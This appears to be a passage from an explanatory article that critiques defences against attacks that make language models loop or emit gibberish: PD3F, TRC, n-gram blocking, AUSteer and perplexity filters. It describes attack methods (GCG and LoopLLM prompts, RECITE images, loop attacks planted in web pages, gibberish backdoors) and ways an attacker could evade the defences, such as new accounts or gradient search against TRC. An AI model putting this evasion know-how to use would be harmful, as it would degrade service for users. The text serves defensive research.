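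The simulated server processed only one request at a time, a setting the researchers chose to make the defence as effective as possible. Real servers usually process many requests together, so one long answer delays other users less and a scheduler helps less.

PD3F detected at least 90% of attacks in every combination of model and attack, and nearly all on average. Zhang and colleagues report a "false prediction rate" of about 1% on average and up to 6.6% on Mistral-7B. This is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal requests that caused an alarm, so it depends on how common attacks are. For example, if 7 of 107 alarms are false and attacks then become ten times rarer, the 100 true alarms fall to 10, and 7 of 17 alarms (41%) are false.

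The normal requests in the tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice tests and short programs, but none called for a long answer. The false-alarm rate for a user who wants a 3,000-word story is therefore unknown. Zhang and colleagues say that requests for long answers would fall in a region of their two indexes where no tested request fell.

The scheduling calculations took less than a hundredth of a second per round. Without any attack, five of the six models completed requests about as fast as before, or somewhat faster. Llama-3.1-70B took 7,916 seconds instead of 4,750 to process the same requests, which is 67% longer, although Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as comparable.

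Accuracy on MMLU fell by 4 or 5 percentage points in all three models tested. Mathematics accuracy rose in two of them and stayed the same in the third. Each test used only 100 questions, so the drops on MMLU could be due to chance.

The reputation system gives each new user a score that allows an answer of the maximum length, so an attacker can avoid the stopping rule by repeatedly opening new accounts. The system also penalises whoever sent the request, so a user who asks for a summary of a web page will lose priority if someone has planted a loop attack in the page. Even when PD3F stops that answer, the text up to that point may still be a loop.

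### Damping the loop inside the model

Tokenwise Residual Comparison (TRC), which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to prevent the loop instead of cutting it short. It weakens a few entries, or *coordinates*, of the residual stream. The developer first calibrates it on examples of loops and normal answers:

1. Find the length of each loop's repeating unit, *q* tokens, using the coverage rule described in the first section.
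2. At each layer, compare what the layer adds to the residual stream at one token with what it adds *q* tokens later. In a loop of "The library opens at nine.", this compares "nine" in one copy with "nine" in the next. If a normal answer has no repeating unit, compare neighbouring tokens.
3. Average the absolute differences for each coordinate, over all the comparisons.
4. Choose a layer where these differences are much smaller in loops than in normal answers.
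5. In that layer, select the 5% of coordinates with the largest differences in loops. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this is about 100 coordinates.
6. When the model is running, reduce those coordinates in the residual stream before the layer adds its own contribution. Do this for every token of every request.

The fourth step looks for a layer that keeps doing nearly the same thing in each cycle. It gives each layer this score and picks the lowest:

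$$\text{score}_l = a_l\left(1 + \frac{e_l}{\bar{e}}\right)$$

Here $a_l$ is the average difference in loops divided by the average difference in normal answers, and $e_l$ measures how much the differences in loops change over the next three layers. A typical value of the same quantity in normal answers is $\bar{e}$. If one layer has an $a_l$ of 0.2 and an $e_l$ half the typical value, its score is 0.3. If another has an $a_l$ of 0.5 and a typical $e_l$, its score is 1. The software would choose the layer that scores 0.3.

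The score also sets the strength of the damping, which was about 73% in the main tests. A selected coordinate with a value of 10 would therefore become 2.7.

The method nearly always selected one of the first four layers, and for attention usually the second. These are much earlier than the middle and final layers where Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied the same damping in later layers, it could still suppress loops, but it reduced accuracy on normal questions much more than damping in early layers did.

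It's less clear why the method works. TRC chooses a layer where little changes from cycle to cycle, then damps the coordinates that change most. The researchers don't fully explain why those coordinates should sustain the loop.

Some of the evidence is causal. In looping runs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing the selected coordinates at the first layer with values from a matching normal run stopped 80% of the loops. Replacing the same number of random coordinates stopped 40%, so about half of the effect could come from any disturbance of that size. Even an arbitrary change may spoil an attack prompt found by gradient search, because such prompts are fitted to the model's exact calculations. The main tests don't include a version of TRC that damps random coordinates, so they don't show how much TRC's selection of coordinates adds in practice.

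### How the defences compare

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared TRC with length limits, n-gram blocking and an adapted version of AUSteer, Zijian Feng and colleagues' 2026 method for adjusting individual internal activations. The table's first two columns of figures show averages across all eight combinations of model and attack. The other columns show loop rates on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Defence | Average length | Average loop rate | RECITE images | GCG prompts | LoopLLM prompts |
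|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,693 | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Length limit | 618 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| N-gram blocking | 26 | 1.5% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| AUSteer | 1,865 | 48% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| TRC | 864 | 28.5% | 0% | 60% | 28% |

The paper reports that TRC cut the loop rate by an average of 57%. This figure is in percentage points, since the rate fell from 85.5% to 28.5%. The relative cut is two-thirds.

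The results vary a lot between attacks. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests 25 examples for each combination. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TRC would then have stopped all 25 loops from RECITE and 10 of the 25 from GCG. With LoopLLM prompts, the number of loops would have fallen only from eight to seven, which could easily be chance.

TRC also seems either to stop an answer early or to let it run to the limit. With GCG prompts, the average length was still 2,470 tokens, as one would expect if 60% of the answers had run to the limit of 4,096 and the rest had stopped after about 30.

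With RECITE on the same model, TRC's outputs averaged 62 tokens, the same as under the length limit, but none of them was a loop.

AUSteer raised the loop rate for LoopLLM prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 32% to 84%, but it reduced loops in the other two image-reading models. AUSteer wasn't designed to stop loops, and its developers might have adapted it better.

N-gram blocking did best by a wide margin, but the test measures only length and repetition. If the software forbids every repeated phrase, an attacked model may write something unrelated or stop after a few words, and the loop rate would still be zero. The same applies to TRC, so neither result shows how many users would have got a correct answer.

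### Do the tests reveal the cost to normal answers?

TRC had little effect on accuracy on normal questions. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, accuracy fell from 82% to 81.5%, or one question in 200. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, the model with TRC scored 78.5%, within one question of the unmodified model.

These benchmarks would be poor at revealing harm to longer answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers on ScienceQA averaged about two tokens. A two-token answer can't contain a repeated three-token phrase, so blocking such repeats within the answer would not affect it. The same setting would break both the opening-hours table and the Python program.

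TRC lowered MMLU scores by at most two percentage points in tests on text-only and reasoning models. Reasoning models may be a better test because they can write much longer answers, but they scored between 97% and 100% without TRC, so the sample may have been too easy to reveal small losses. TRC's effect on speed was also uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B slowed by 13%, from 22.6 to 19.6 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-3B became slightly faster.

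The researchers also studied the model's internal activity during requested repetition, using five examples from the test in the first section in which a model had to write one word ten times. The layer scores resembled those of ordinary answers, not those of loops. This suggests that TRC responds to more than repeated words, but it doesn't show that the model would still write exactly ten copies with the damping switched on.

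A better test would have a model write tables with repeated values, long programs, song lyrics and standard legal clauses, and compare its answers with and without each defence. Software could check whether every value in the tables is right and whether the programs run.

### Will they work against new attacks?

A developer can calibrate TRC only on attacks that already exist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues calibrated it on one attack per model, tested it on separate examples, and kept the same settings for the other attacks. For the image-reading models, they calibrated it on RECITE, and TRC cut that attack's average loop rate from 93% to 8%. For the GCG and LoopLLM prompts, the average fell from 81% to 41%.

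TRC therefore transfers to other attacks, but works less well on them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because RECITE uses images while the other two use text, and loops from images may be easier to stop.

Results for small text-only models are more encouraging. After calibration on GCG, TRC cut the time spent generating answers to LoopLLM prompts by 91% on Qwen2.5-3B and 97% on Llama-3.2-3B. For prompts that place repeated tokens at the start of the model's reply, the reductions were 97% and 98%.

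These tests included only loops that repeat one or two tokens, so they don't show whether TRC works on the longer reflective loops that reasoning models can fall into.

An attacker may also know about TRC and have a copy of the protected model. Because TRC's damping is fixed after calibration, they could run the gradient search on that copy to look for prompts that still cause loops. The published tests used prompts that researchers had optimised and screened without TRC, so they measure how well it stops existing prompts but not how hard it would be to find new ones. N-gram blocking is more predictable against such an attacker, because the software can forbid exact repeats whatever the prompt does to the model. The attacker can still aim for a loop that includes a counter, or for endless text that doesn't repeat.

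### Catching gibberish that does not repeat

None of these tests measures how well a defence catches gibberish that doesn't repeat. RecurrentDetector detects recurring internal activity, PD3F detects requests that use a lot of computation, and TRC is trained on examples of loops. A dozen unrelated words would give them little to detect. N-gram blocking can make gibberish more likely, since it forces the model to choose less probable tokens.

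The most obvious method is a perplexity filter, in which a separate, clean model scores short stretches of the output. A 50-token stretch with a perplexity of 10,000 would stand out from ordinary prose. The scoring model can be small. One with 1 billion parameters would add roughly 4% to the computation of a 27-billion-parameter model. The filter would also flag passwords, rare languages and some technical notation, so the provider would need exceptions or a second check.

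The model's own token probabilities might be enough to detect some backdoors. A model trained to answer a trigger with random tokens should give all tokens similar probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000, its entropy would be about 11.5 nats, compared with about 2.5 for text with a perplexity of 12. The software running the model already has these probabilities, so the check would add almost no computation. It would miss a model trained to output one fixed nonsense string, because that model would give each token in the string a high probability. The idea still needs testing.

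A language model could also read the output and check whether it makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this type of monitor flagged all the GCG and P-DoS outputs but no more than half of the AutoDoS outputs, which are long but coherent. The monitor should be a separate model, because a model with poisoned or damaged weights may fail to detect nonsense in its own output.

Software that detects gibberish can discard the answer and try again, which may work if the cause was an unlucky choice of token. If the cause is a backdoor, the trigger is still in the prompt and the second answer will probably be gibberish too, so the software should send the request to a different model.
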